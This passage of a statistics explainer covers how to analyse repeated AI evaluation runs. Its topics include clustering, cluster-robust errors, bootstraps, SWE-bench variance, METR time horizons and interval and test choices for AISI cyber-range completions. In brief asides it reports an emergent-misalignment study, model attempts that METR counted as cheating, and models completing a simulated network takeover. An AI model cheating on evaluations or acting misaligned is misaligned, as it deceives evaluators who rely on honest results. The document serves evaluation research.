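Evaluations that ask a model each question many times have the same structure, with the question as the cluster. *Large Language Model Research Requires Accounting for Correlated Responses*, a conference poster, reports that a paper in the medical journal *JAMA* contained misleading statements about statistical significance because its analysis didn't account for the correlation between repeated answers.

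Two studies from 2026 avoid the mistake. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measures the cultural values of language models with vignettes, short scenarios that offer two defensible choices, and uses the vignette as the unit of analysis. If a model answered each of 225 vignettes 30 times, the data would have 6,750 rows, but the model would still have faced only 225 different situations.

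*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why training a model on narrow bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Its unit of inference is the prompt. In one condition, 27.7 per cent of 2,100 answers were misaligned, with a 95 per cent interval of 21.3 to 34.6 per cent. If the answers had been independent, the interval would have been about 25.8 to 29.6 per cent. The published interval is about as wide as one from roughly 170 independent answers. The 2,100 answers came from 83 prompts, and more than half came from just eight of them, which each received 50 answers from each of three trained models. To learn how often this kind of training produces misalignment, a researcher would also have to treat the trained models as a cluster level, and three models are very few for that purpose.

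### Methods that keep each run together

The simplest method is to reduce each run to one number and compare those numbers, as Hurlbert advised for ecological experiments. In the coding-agent study, the analyst would calculate the share of turns with an outside command in each run, then apply a *t*-test for unequal variances to the five shares per arm. The difference between the averages is 9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about −22 to 40 points, but the interval is only a rough guide because one run is extreme. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, language-model judges give one score to each of 27 conversations of 12 turns, so there are no turn scores to pool.

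*Cluster-robust standard errors* let the analyst keep the turn-level data. The analyst fits an ordinary model to all turns and computes each turn's residual, the difference between its observed and predicted value. The method adds up the residuals within each run before squaring them. Residuals in the same direction accumulate and increase the standard error, while independent residuals mostly cancel. The analyst does not have to specify how turns depend on each other.

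The whole-run bootstrap works like Schessl's resampling of conversations. The analyst draws complete runs with replacement within each arm, recalculates the difference between arms, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the results. Resampling single turns would break up the runs and hide the dependence between turns in the same run.

A *mixed model* explicitly represents the dependence between turns by giving each run its own offset from the arm's average and estimating how much these offsets vary. If an effect may differ between runs, the model can also include a separate effect for each run. It can handle several levels, such as turns within conversations within users, if each level has enough units.

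If every run has the same length and all turns of a run belong to one arm, the first three methods and a linear mixed model all estimate the same difference. Summarizing each run separately then loses nothing, and readers can check the result from a table of ten numbers. If run lengths differ, the analyst must choose between the turn-level rate, which gives long runs more weight, and the mean of per-run rates, which weights all runs equally.

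### Corrections that fail with few clusters

Cluster-robust standard errors and the bootstrap both rely on having many clusters. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, found that standard cluster-robust tests can reject a true null hypothesis too often with five to thirty clusters. Didenko and colleagues put the minimum at about 50 clusters, citing later work by Cameron and Miller. They add that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5 per cent level give false positives 8 to 12 per cent of the time.

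With two arms of five runs each, the basic cluster-robust formula underestimates the variance by 20 per cent on average. It measures how far the five run averages lie from their arm's average, which is calculated from those same runs and so lies too close to them. The test also compares its statistic with 1.96, the threshold for large samples, although the correct threshold for ten runs is 2.31. If run averages follow a normal distribution with equal variance in both arms, the two errors together raise the false-positive rate from 5 to about 12 per cent. The rate is about 9 per cent with eight runs per arm and about 6 per cent with twenty. The small-sample adjustments in common software lower the rate for five runs to between 6 and 7 per cent, but uneven runs can raise it again.

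The ordinary bootstrap underestimates the variance by the same 20 per cent. It also draws only from runs the study observed. In the coding-agent study, about a third of the resamples from the plain arm would omit the run with 24 outside commands. Mixed models can also fail with few runs, because they may estimate the variation between runs as zero and then treat the turns as independent.

Several remedies help:

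- A *t*-test on run summaries uses the correct variance and threshold from the start.
- A version of cluster-robust errors known as CR2 enlarges the residuals to offset the bias, and analysts usually combine it with a threshold that reflects the small number of clusters. The Kenward–Roger adjustment does a similar job for linear mixed models.
- Cameron, Gelbach and Miller recommend the *wild cluster bootstrap*. It first fits a model without the effect of interest. It then reverses the signs of all residuals in a randomly chosen set of runs, recalculates the test statistic on the altered data, and repeats this many times to see how large the statistic becomes by chance. In their simulations, such methods reduced rejection rates of 10 per cent to the intended 5 per cent.
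- A permutation test, the shuffling of whole runs that gave a p-value of 0.88 for the coding agent, keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5 per cent for any number of runs and any pattern of dependence within them, provided that the company assigned runs to arms at random.

Permutation tests need more care when the statistic is a correlation between two turn-level measures. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, warn that shuffling time points within a series is generally invalid because it destroys the autocorrelation and makes chance correlations look weaker than they are. With several independent runs, an analyst can instead pair the metric from one run with the label from another. If the metric and label are related, correlations within runs should exceed those between mismatched runs.

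These remedies correct the false-positive rate, but they cannot add information. Schessl's five users would remain five clusters under any of them.

### When turn-level analysis is worth the trouble

Turn-level data are most useful when the condition changes within a run. Suppose the software company shows its notice on a random half of the turns in every run, instead of in half of the runs. A run that goes badly then affects both conditions equally, so its overall level cancels out of the comparison.

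With 8 runs of 40 turns and an ICC of 0.2, varying the notice within runs would give a standard error of the difference of 0.10 standard deviations of the turn-level measure. If four runs had the notice throughout and four never had it, the standard error would be 0.33, and the company would need 88 runs to reduce it to 0.10. Varying the notice within runs has this advantage only if the notice has a similar effect in every run and no effect on later turns. An agent that remembers the notice from turn 10 will probably still follow it at turn 11, in which case the company would have to compare whole runs. Even when the notice varies within runs, the analyst can calculate one difference per run and test the eight differences.

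Questions about timing also require turn-level data. Ohio State University's *Dyadic Multinomial Logistic Growth Tutorial* (2023) uses 59 conversations in which one stranger told another about a current problem. Researchers had coded each speaking turn as one of six types, such as a question, advice or an acknowledgement. The tutorial models how the mix of types changes during a conversation. An average per conversation would hide a shift from questions early on to advice near the end. An evaluator could use the same approach to check whether an agent runs commands outside its folder more often after a failed test, or whether a safety instruction loses its effect after 50 turns. More turns per run would show such a change in finer detail, but the evaluator would need more runs to learn whether it is typical of the agent.

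## 60,000 coding runs: repeated runs, tasks and what an interval covers

Runs on the same task tend to have similar results, much as turns of the same run do, because some tasks are easy for an agent and others are beyond it. A benchmark score is uncertain both because the same agent may do better or worse on a second attempt and because a different set of tasks may be easier or harder. Repeating every task reduces only the uncertainty from variation between attempts.

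Bjarnason and colleagues measured that first kind on SWE-bench Verified, where agents try to resolve 500 real issues from open-source software. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results) and two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Each of the 12 combinations made ten *passes*, where a pass is one attempt at all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

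### Ten scores for the same agent

The best and worst of a combination's ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With the R2E-Gym scaffold, for example, Qwen3-32B solved between 21.4 and 26.4 per cent of the tasks. The range grows with the number of passes, so the standard deviation between passes is a better measure of their spread. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points across combinations, with a median of 1.5.

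Suppose a developer tests an old and a new version of an agent with one pass each, and the two are equally good. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points per pass, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least two points 35 per cent of the time and at least three points 16 per cent of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that many papers claim small improvements based on single passes.

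At temperature zero, a model always chooses the most probable token, so repeated runs should in theory be identical. The standard deviation between passes was still 1.0 to 1.8 points, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can change which token is most probable. It was higher than at the model's recommended temperature in four of six comparisons and the same in the other two. Ten passes give too rough an estimate of the standard deviation to show that temperature zero makes agents less consistent, but it clearly did not make them repeatable. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's result with the nano-agent scaffold from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent.

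With DeepSWE-preview and nano-agent, two runs first differed at a median of the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature zero. In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were the same. One run then searched a single file for the code it had to change, while the other searched the whole directory. The run that searched a single file put its patch in the wrong place and failed, and the other succeeded. Early divergence alone does not explain why outcomes differ, since runs with the same outcome also diverge early.

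SWE-bench Verified has since lost credibility as a measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The finding about variance still holds, because it concerns how much a score changes while the tasks and tests stay the same. If a task's tests reject every correct solution, an agent fails it in every pass and the task adds nothing to the spread, so scores might vary more on a repaired benchmark.

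Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running several passes per agent and using a power calculation to choose how many. At the median standard deviation, nine passes per agent give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true improvement of two points, and an improvement of one point requires 36. Their formula treats the standard deviation as known, so it overstates the power of very small studies. For an improvement of five points, the formula gives only two passes per agent, but a *t*-test that estimates the standard deviation from those four scores would detect the improvement only about 45 per cent of the time.

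They also advise evaluators to report pass@*k*, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^*k*, the share it solves in all *k*. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym scored 34.4 per cent on average. It solved 52.9 per cent of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5 per cent in all five.

### These tasks or tasks like these

Nine passes per agent can show that one agent is better than another on these 500 tasks, but not that it would also be better on 500 other software issues. If the comparison is limited to these tasks, they are fixed and the uncertainty comes only from the runs. A claim about other issues treats the tasks as a sample, so the task is the unit of analysis.

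Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the second question into the statistics of language-model evaluation. Miller, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The variance of the average score then has two parts:

variance = between-task variance/*n* + within-task variance/(*nK*),

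where *n* is the number of tasks and *K* the number of runs per task. The between-task variance measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from task to task. The within-task variance measures how much the outcome changes when the agent repeats a task. If the tasks are fixed, the first term drops out.

Both parts can be large. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. Repeated runs add information mainly for that last group.

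The scores for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym allow a worked example. The standard deviation between passes was 1.5 points, and 500 × 0.015² gives a within-task variance of about 0.113. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with an average of 0.344 is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226, so the between-task variance is also about 0.113. These are the resulting standard errors, in percentage points:

| Passes over the 500 tasks | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for tasks like these |
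|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Every further pass makes the estimate for these 500 tasks more precise. When the estimate is meant to generalize to similar tasks, more passes over the same 500 can't bring the standard error below 1.5 points, and four passes already bring it to 1.7. One pass over 1,000 different tasks would bring it to 1.5 points with the same number of runs as two passes over 500. For this kind of estimate, more passes add little once the within-task variance divided by *K*, the number of passes, is small compared with the between-task variance.

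The difference is much greater in small evaluations. With the same variances, 120 runs spread over 120 tasks give a standard error of 4 points, while 40 runs on each of three tasks give one of 20 points. The software company in the invented example has only one task, so even a thousand runs would show only how its notice works in one repository. That may be enough for a company that only wants to know whether an update has broken its agent on its own test set, but a claim that one model is better at programming than another requires many tasks.

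Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. For example, if a model's success rate on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, the variance of a single answer is 1/4. Two-thirds of that variance lies within questions, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the variance is still 1/4 but all of it lies between questions, where repeats cannot reduce it.

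The main weakness of this approach is that the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are not a random sample of all software work. An interval for "tasks like these" therefore covers chance variation in which tasks were included, but not bias in how the benchmark's designers chose them.

### Shared sources and paired differences

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, which is not true of many benchmarks. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller recommends cluster-robust standard errors, here with each passage as a cluster. For an Anthropic model on DROP, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which translates each of 250 maths problems into ten languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. The tasks in SWE-bench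 Verified also come from a much smaller number of code repositories, so the values in the right-hand column of the table above are probably too low.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, Miller recommends calculating the difference in their scores on each task and then the standard error of those differences. This cancels out the difficulty of each task, just as the level of a run cancels out when a condition varies within runs. If both agents' scores have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between the scores. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks, so pairing lowers the variance by 30 to 70 per cent without extra runs.

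One of Miller's examples understates the gain. For a correlation of 0.5, the paper gives a reduction of one-third, but its formula gives one-half. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point difference therefore requires about 727 questions, not the published 969.

Pairing is just as useful for testing a safeguard. An evaluator can run the agent with and without the safeguard on each task and average the differences. The precision of that average depends on how much the safeguard's effect varies between tasks, rather than on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. With only one or two tasks, the evaluator can't estimate that variation with any confidence.

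### Consistency on GAIA and FRAMES

In the workshop paper *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues propose that evaluators report the intraclass correlation, here the share of variance due to differences between tasks, next to every accuracy score. They tested models on all 165 GAIA validation questions, which require reasoning and tools at three levels of difficulty, and on 50 FRAMES questions, which require facts from several documents. Most models answered each question 64 times.

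GPT-5 attempted each of the 26 questions in GAIA's hardest level 64 times, or 1,664 attempts in total. It was right 44.2 per cent of the time, but the 95 per cent interval still runs from 28 to 60 per cent. Four attempts per question would have raised the standard error only from 7.8 to 8.4 percentage points, at a sixteenth of the cost. The paper also gives a formula that pools all attempts, which would have produced an interval of only about 42 to 47 per cent, but the published intervals evidently come from the question averages.

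On this level, the intraclass correlation was 0.63 for GPT-5 and 0.30 for GPT-4o, which answered 6.6 per cent correctly. Both models could search the web. Mustahsan and colleagues take the increases in accuracy and intraclass correlation together as a sign that GPT-5 is more reliable as well as more capable. They argue that an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation also improves.

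But the intraclass correlation depends on the spread of difficulty as well as on consistency. The published figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 therefore varied more from one attempt to the next, and its intraclass correlation was higher only because its success rate differed far more between questions. GPT-4o varied little because it nearly always failed. To compare consistency, an evaluator should look at the within-task variance, which Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting. The standard error of the paired difference is a better guide to whether an accuracy gain is real.

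Mustahsan and colleagues' estimates of the intraclass correlation also fall as the number of attempts grows. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimate was 0.43 with two attempts per task, 0.38 with four and 0.30 with 64. They attribute this to regression to the mean. A simpler explanation is that they estimate the between-task variance from the variance of the task averages, which also includes the within-task variance divided by the number of attempts. This bias alone would produce values of about 0.40 with four attempts and 0.35 with eight, close to the published 0.38 and 0.34. Subtracting the extra variance corrects for the bias, which otherwise makes agents look more consistent than they are when there are few attempts per task.

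### METR's time-horizon intervals

METR's intervals allow for three levels of variation. Its 50 per cent *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR runs each model about six to eight times on each of 228 tasks, mostly in software, and fits the curve

probability of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* the model's time horizon and β the steepness of the decline.

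The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes the *hierarchical bootstrap* used to compute the intervals. It works like the whole-run bootstrap, but it draws families first, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts within each chosen task, and fits the curve to each new data set. Drawing whole families has the same purpose as Miller's clustering, since a model that solves one task in a family will often solve the others.

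The resulting intervals are wide. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, counting attempts as failures if the model had cheated. When METR discarded those attempts instead, several long tasks had no data left, and the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards neither result as a robust measurement.

The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that tasks a model solves about half the time have the most influence on the interval. For the strongest models of 2026, those tasks take a human many hours, but only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more. None takes longer than 30 hours, so the data do little to limit how high the horizon could be, and the upper end of the interval is much further from the estimate than the lower end.

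A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 12 hours to just over seven when METR left out the 15 per cent of tasks that are public, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning research tasks. Adding tasks reduces this uncertainty, whereas more attempts at the same tasks would not help much. When METR raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

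The interval leaves out uncertainty about the task lengths and the shape of the curve, because the bootstrap treats both as fixed. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Other reasonable curves would lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent.

The intervals are too wide, however, for questions about a fixed set of tasks. When METR moved its tests to new software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new systems. All five horizons from the new system fell within the intervals from the old one, but METR notes that these intervals overstate the variation between runs because they also include variation from drawing new tasks. A paired *t*-test across tasks showed that two models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the old system.

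Comparisons between models benefit from pairing too. METR (2026) explains that error bars are somewhat smaller for comparisons of time horizons than for single models, because models tend to do well on the same tasks, but that it still makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent ahead. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so overlapping intervals do not mean that two models are equally good. To compare two models, an analyst should draw the same families and tasks for both in every round of the bootstrap and calculate the ratio of their horizons.

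## Three completions in ten attempts: intervals, tests and power with few runs

Some evaluations consist of one long task, so an evaluator can only reduce the uncertainty by repeating it. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", for example, simulates a corporate network in which an agent must complete a chain of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that an early version of this Anthropic model had finished the chain in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had finished it. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint of the same model and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

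One genuine completion is enough to show that a model can complete this range. Ten runs suit that question well, because a model with a true completion rate of 30 per cent has a 97 per cent chance of finishing at least once. It is much harder to establish how often each model finishes and whether the later checkpoint is better than the early one. More attempts also don't show what a model could do on a defended network because, as AISI points out, the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

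### Four intervals for the same three completions

If the runs are independent and each has the same probability of success, the number of completions follows a binomial distribution. The *Clopper–Pearson* or "exact" interval comes directly from that distribution. Three or more completions in ten attempts would occur 2.5 per cent of the time at a true rate of 6.7 per cent, and three or fewer would occur 2.5 per cent of the time at a true rate of 65.2 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for 3 of 10 therefore runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The same calculation for 6 of 10 gives 26 to 88 per cent.

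The most familiar formula, the *Wald* interval, is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*),

where *p̂* is the observed rate and *n* the number of runs. It relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. It also uses the observed rate to calculate the standard error, which is risky when that rate comes from ten runs.

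The *Wilson* interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error separately for each possible true rate. It contains every rate that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed one. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible true rate is before the runs. Combining the prior with the data gives the *posterior*, and a 95 per cent *credible interval* contains the middle 95 per cent of the posterior. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. With that prior, *k* completions in *n* runs give the posterior Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), which is Beta(4, 8) for 3 completions in 10 runs.

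The table gives all four intervals. Its last two columns show *coverage*, the probability that an interval from ten runs will contain the true rate. Coverage should be 95 per cent.

| Method | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Coverage at a true rate of 30% | Coverage at a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 2–58% | 30–90% | 84% | 65% |
| Wilson | 11–60% | 31–83% | 92% | 93% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 7–65% | 26–88% | 99% | 99% |
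| Bayesian, uniform prior | 11–61% | 31–83% | 92% | 93% |

Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95 per cent coverage at every true rate, so its intervals are wider. Wilson and the uniform-prior interval average close to 95 per cent coverage but fall below it at some rates. An evaluator who needs a guarantee should use Clopper–Pearson, and one who wants a typical margin of error can use either of the other two. The Wald interval has no advantage with so few runs.

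The Wald interval fails completely when every run has the same outcome, because its width is then zero. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in its narrower cyber suite on every attempt. For five successes in five attempts, the Wald interval runs from 100 to 100 per cent, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 48 to 100 per cent.

All four methods assume independent runs. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than a binomial distribution predicts, especially with agents. Ten attempts at a cyber range might share a fault in the simulated network or a temporary problem with the model's servers. Even an intraclass correlation of 0.1 would give a design effect of 1.9, so the ten runs would provide about as much information as five independent runs.

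### The simulations of Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100 per cent. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which made 80,000 in total. Because they knew the true rate behind each data set, they could count how often each method's interval contained it.

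Intervals based on the central limit theorem and the ordinary bootstrap missed the true rate too often. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. An exact calculation for ten runs under the same set-up gives an average coverage of 77 per cent for the Wald interval. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their nominal level at all four sample sizes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either for a single model and consider Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary.

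The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method because the simulation draws the true rates from a uniform distribution, which is also the prior for the Bayesian intervals. Their average coverage is therefore correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with other distributions and with fixed rates. When the prior did not match, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but they generally covered the true rate at least as often as the standard formula's intervals did.

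Their case against frequentist methods is weaker for clustered questions, such as several questions about one text. They tested only basic clustered standard errors, without corrections for few clusters such as CR2 or the wild cluster bootstrap. In that comparison, only a Bayesian model with a term for the clusters reached the right coverage, and they knew of no readily available frequentist alternative.

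Bowyer and colleagues agree that the standard formula is good enough when its assumptions hold, but argue that nobody can say in advance how many observations are enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the software package evalstats, uses a frequentist framework but acknowledges that one of its own recommended intervals is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. It considers the choice between the two schools less important than reporting some valid measure of uncertainty. It does not yet recommend a method for comparing two independent sets of runs, a comparison it describes as uncommon in AI evaluation, although AISI's comparison of its two checkpoints is of this kind.

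### Fisher's exact test for six against three

The later checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 runs and the early one in 3 of 10, so 9 of the 20 runs finished. Fisher's exact test treats that total as fixed. If the checkpoints did not differ, each of the 167,960 possible sets of 9 runs would be equally likely to be the set that finished.

To get the observed split, six of the nine must come from the later checkpoint's ten runs and three from the early checkpoint's ten. The first can happen in 210 ways and the second in 120, which makes 25,200 combinations. More extreme splits in the same direction are rarer:

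| Completions, later checkpoint | Completions, early checkpoint | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 25,200 |
| 7 | 2 | 5,400 |
| 8 | 1 | 450 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 |

These add up to 31,060, or 18.5 per cent of all choices. Splits at least this uneven in the other direction are equally common, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37. A gap of three or more completions would occur in over a third of such comparisons even if the checkpoints were equally good.

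Fisher's test is conservative with few runs because, once the total number of completions is fixed, they can be divided between the two arms in only a few ways, and the possible p-values are far apart. With ten runs per arm and a true completion rate of 50 per cent for both models, the test gives a p-value of 0.05 or less only 1.3 per cent of the time. With still fewer runs, the p-value may stay above 0.05 even when one model completes every run and the other completes none, a limit the next section examines.

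*Barnard's test* and *Boschloo's test* let the total number of completions vary, so they consider all 121 possible results, from 0 to 10 completions in each arm. They add up the probabilities of the results at least as extreme as the observed one. That sum depends on the unknown common success rate, so both tests calculate it for every possible rate and report the highest value. To measure how extreme a result is, Barnard's test, in its usual form, uses the difference in success rates divided by its standard error, while Boschloo's uses the p-value from Fisher's test. Both tests give p = 0.26 for six completions against three.

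Neither 0.37 nor 0.26 is significant, but the choice of test can change whether a result is significant. If the later checkpoint had finished eight runs instead of six, Fisher's test would have given 0.07 and the other two 0.04. Boschloo's test is never less powerful than Fisher's and still keeps the false positive rate at or below 5 per cent, so it is a better default when the number of runs in each arm is fixed in advance. An analyst should name the test before the first run so that the p-values can't influence the choice.

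The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* compared the later checkpoint's 6 of 10 with "only 3 out of 10" for the earlier one. AISI writes that the later checkpoint "delivered stronger cyber results", which is accurate as a description of the attempts. A second result also supports that statement, because the later checkpoint solved another range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never solved it. AISI does not report in its posts how many attempts the earlier checkpoint made on Cooling Tower. If there were ten, a version of Fisher's test that combines the two ranges gives a p-value of 0.07. The evidence that the later checkpoint is better is therefore stronger than 6 against 3 alone, but still not conclusive.

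### How large the difference could be

A p-value of 0.37 does not tell a reader how much better the later checkpoint might be. An interval for the difference does. The *Newcombe* interval builds on the Wilson intervals for the two rates. Its lower limit allows for the possibility that the later checkpoint's rate is lower than observed and the early one's higher:

0.30 − √((0.60 − 0.31)² + (0.60 − 0.30)²) = −0.12.

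Here 0.31 is the lower Wilson limit for 6 of 10, and the second 0.60 is the upper Wilson limit for 3 of 10. The upper limit for the difference uses the other two Wilson limits in the same way and comes to 0.60. The later checkpoint could therefore be anywhere from 12 percentage points worse than the early one to 60 points better. The Wald formula for a difference gives −12 to 72 points. Bowyer and colleagues consider Newcombe's method better than the standard formula but harder to implement.

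The Newcombe interval is equally useful when two results are the same. GPT-5.5 and the early Mythos Preview each finished three of ten runs, but the interval for their difference extends from −36 to 36 percentage points, so the data do not show that the two models are equally good.

With independent uniform priors, the Bayesian interval for the difference between the checkpoints is −13 to 60 points, almost the same as Newcombe's. Unlike a p-value, a Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one model is better, which here is 90 per cent for the later checkpoint.

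That figure depends heavily on the prior. Independent uniform priors treat the two checkpoints as unrelated, so rates of 5 per cent for the early one and 95 per cent for the later one are as plausible beforehand as two similar rates. But the checkpoints are versions of one model. Suppose an analyst instead gives a 50 per cent prior probability to no difference and uses the independent uniform priors for the other 50 per cent. The data then raise the probability of a difference only from 50 to 54 per cent, and the probability that the later checkpoint is better drops to 48 per cent. An exact tie between checkpoints is an extreme assumption, and the truth probably lies between these two analyses. Readers can't interpret such a probability unless the report also states the prior.

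Bowyer and colleagues, citing a 1969 result by the statistician Patricia Altham, explain that Fisher's test corresponds to an unusual prior. The one-sided p-value of 0.185 is the posterior probability that the later checkpoint is worse, if the prior amounts to one imaginary failure for the later checkpoint and one imaginary success for the early one. Both imaginary results count against the hypothesis that the later checkpoint is better, and they matter when there are only twenty real results.

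Some evaluators check whether two intervals overlap instead of running a test. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian framework for scoring repeated attempts, recommends declaring a difference only if the credible intervals do not overlap. With ten runs per model, that rule is much stricter than a test at the 5 per cent level. Under a uniform prior, the intervals for 3 of 10 and 9 of 10 overlap, so the rule would not declare a difference, although Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.02. The rule reduces the risk of false claims but would miss many real differences.

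### Forty-two runs per arm

If the true completion rates were the same as the observed ones, 60 per cent for the later checkpoint and 30 per cent for the early one, a non-significant result was likely from the start. With ten runs each, Fisher's test would detect this difference about 12 per cent of the time, and Boschloo's test about 25 per cent.

The usual formula for the number of runs per arm that gives 80 per cent power is

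*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true rates and *p̄* is their average. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent and 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent. For 60 against 30 per cent, the two terms in the brackets are 1.38 and 0.56, and *n* is about 42. Fisher's test would need nearly 50 because of its caution.

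The number grows quickly as the gap shrinks. If the early checkpoint finishes 30 per cent of the time, these are the runs per arm for different rates of the later one:

| True rate of the later checkpoint | Runs per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 70% | 24 |
| 60% | 42 |
| 50% | 93 |
| 40% | 356 |

An evaluator with a fixed number of runs can use the same calculation to find the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that the design would detect with a stated probability, usually 80 per cent. With ten runs per model and a true completion rate of 30 per cent for one model, the other would need a true rate of about 95 per cent for Fisher's test to detect the difference with that probability, or just under 90 per cent for Boschloo's. An evaluator who does this before the study will know that ten runs per model can reliably separate only models with very different completion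 rates.

AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, so two arms of 42 runs each could use 8.4 billion tokens, compared with at most 2 billion for the 20 attempts it made. Using that many tokens would be hard to justify if AISI mainly wanted to know whether a model could complete the range, because three completions had already shown that one could. It might be justified if a decision about release or access depended on which checkpoint was better.

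Evaluators can also continue until the estimate is precise enough, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces optstop, an AISI tool that does this with Bayesian intervals. It samples more cautiously when the measured rate is below 1 per cent, to avoid stopping just before a rare success. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten attempts per item, it would have cut the number of attempts by 57 to 97 per cent with little change in the scores.

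Those savings came from evaluations with about 2,000 planned attempts each. The user of optstop chooses how narrow the interval must be before runs stop. In Pilditch's tests, the limit was a 97 per cent interval 5 percentage points wide, which would take roughly 1,600 runs of a single task at a true rate of 30 per cent. A more realistic target for a cyber range would be a 95 per cent interval 30 points wide, which takes about 36 runs at the same rate. Whatever the target, the stopping rule should be based on the width of the interval, because an evaluator who keeps adding runs until the p-value drops below 0.05 will get false positives far more than 5 per cent of the time.

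### HiBayES and borrowing information between models

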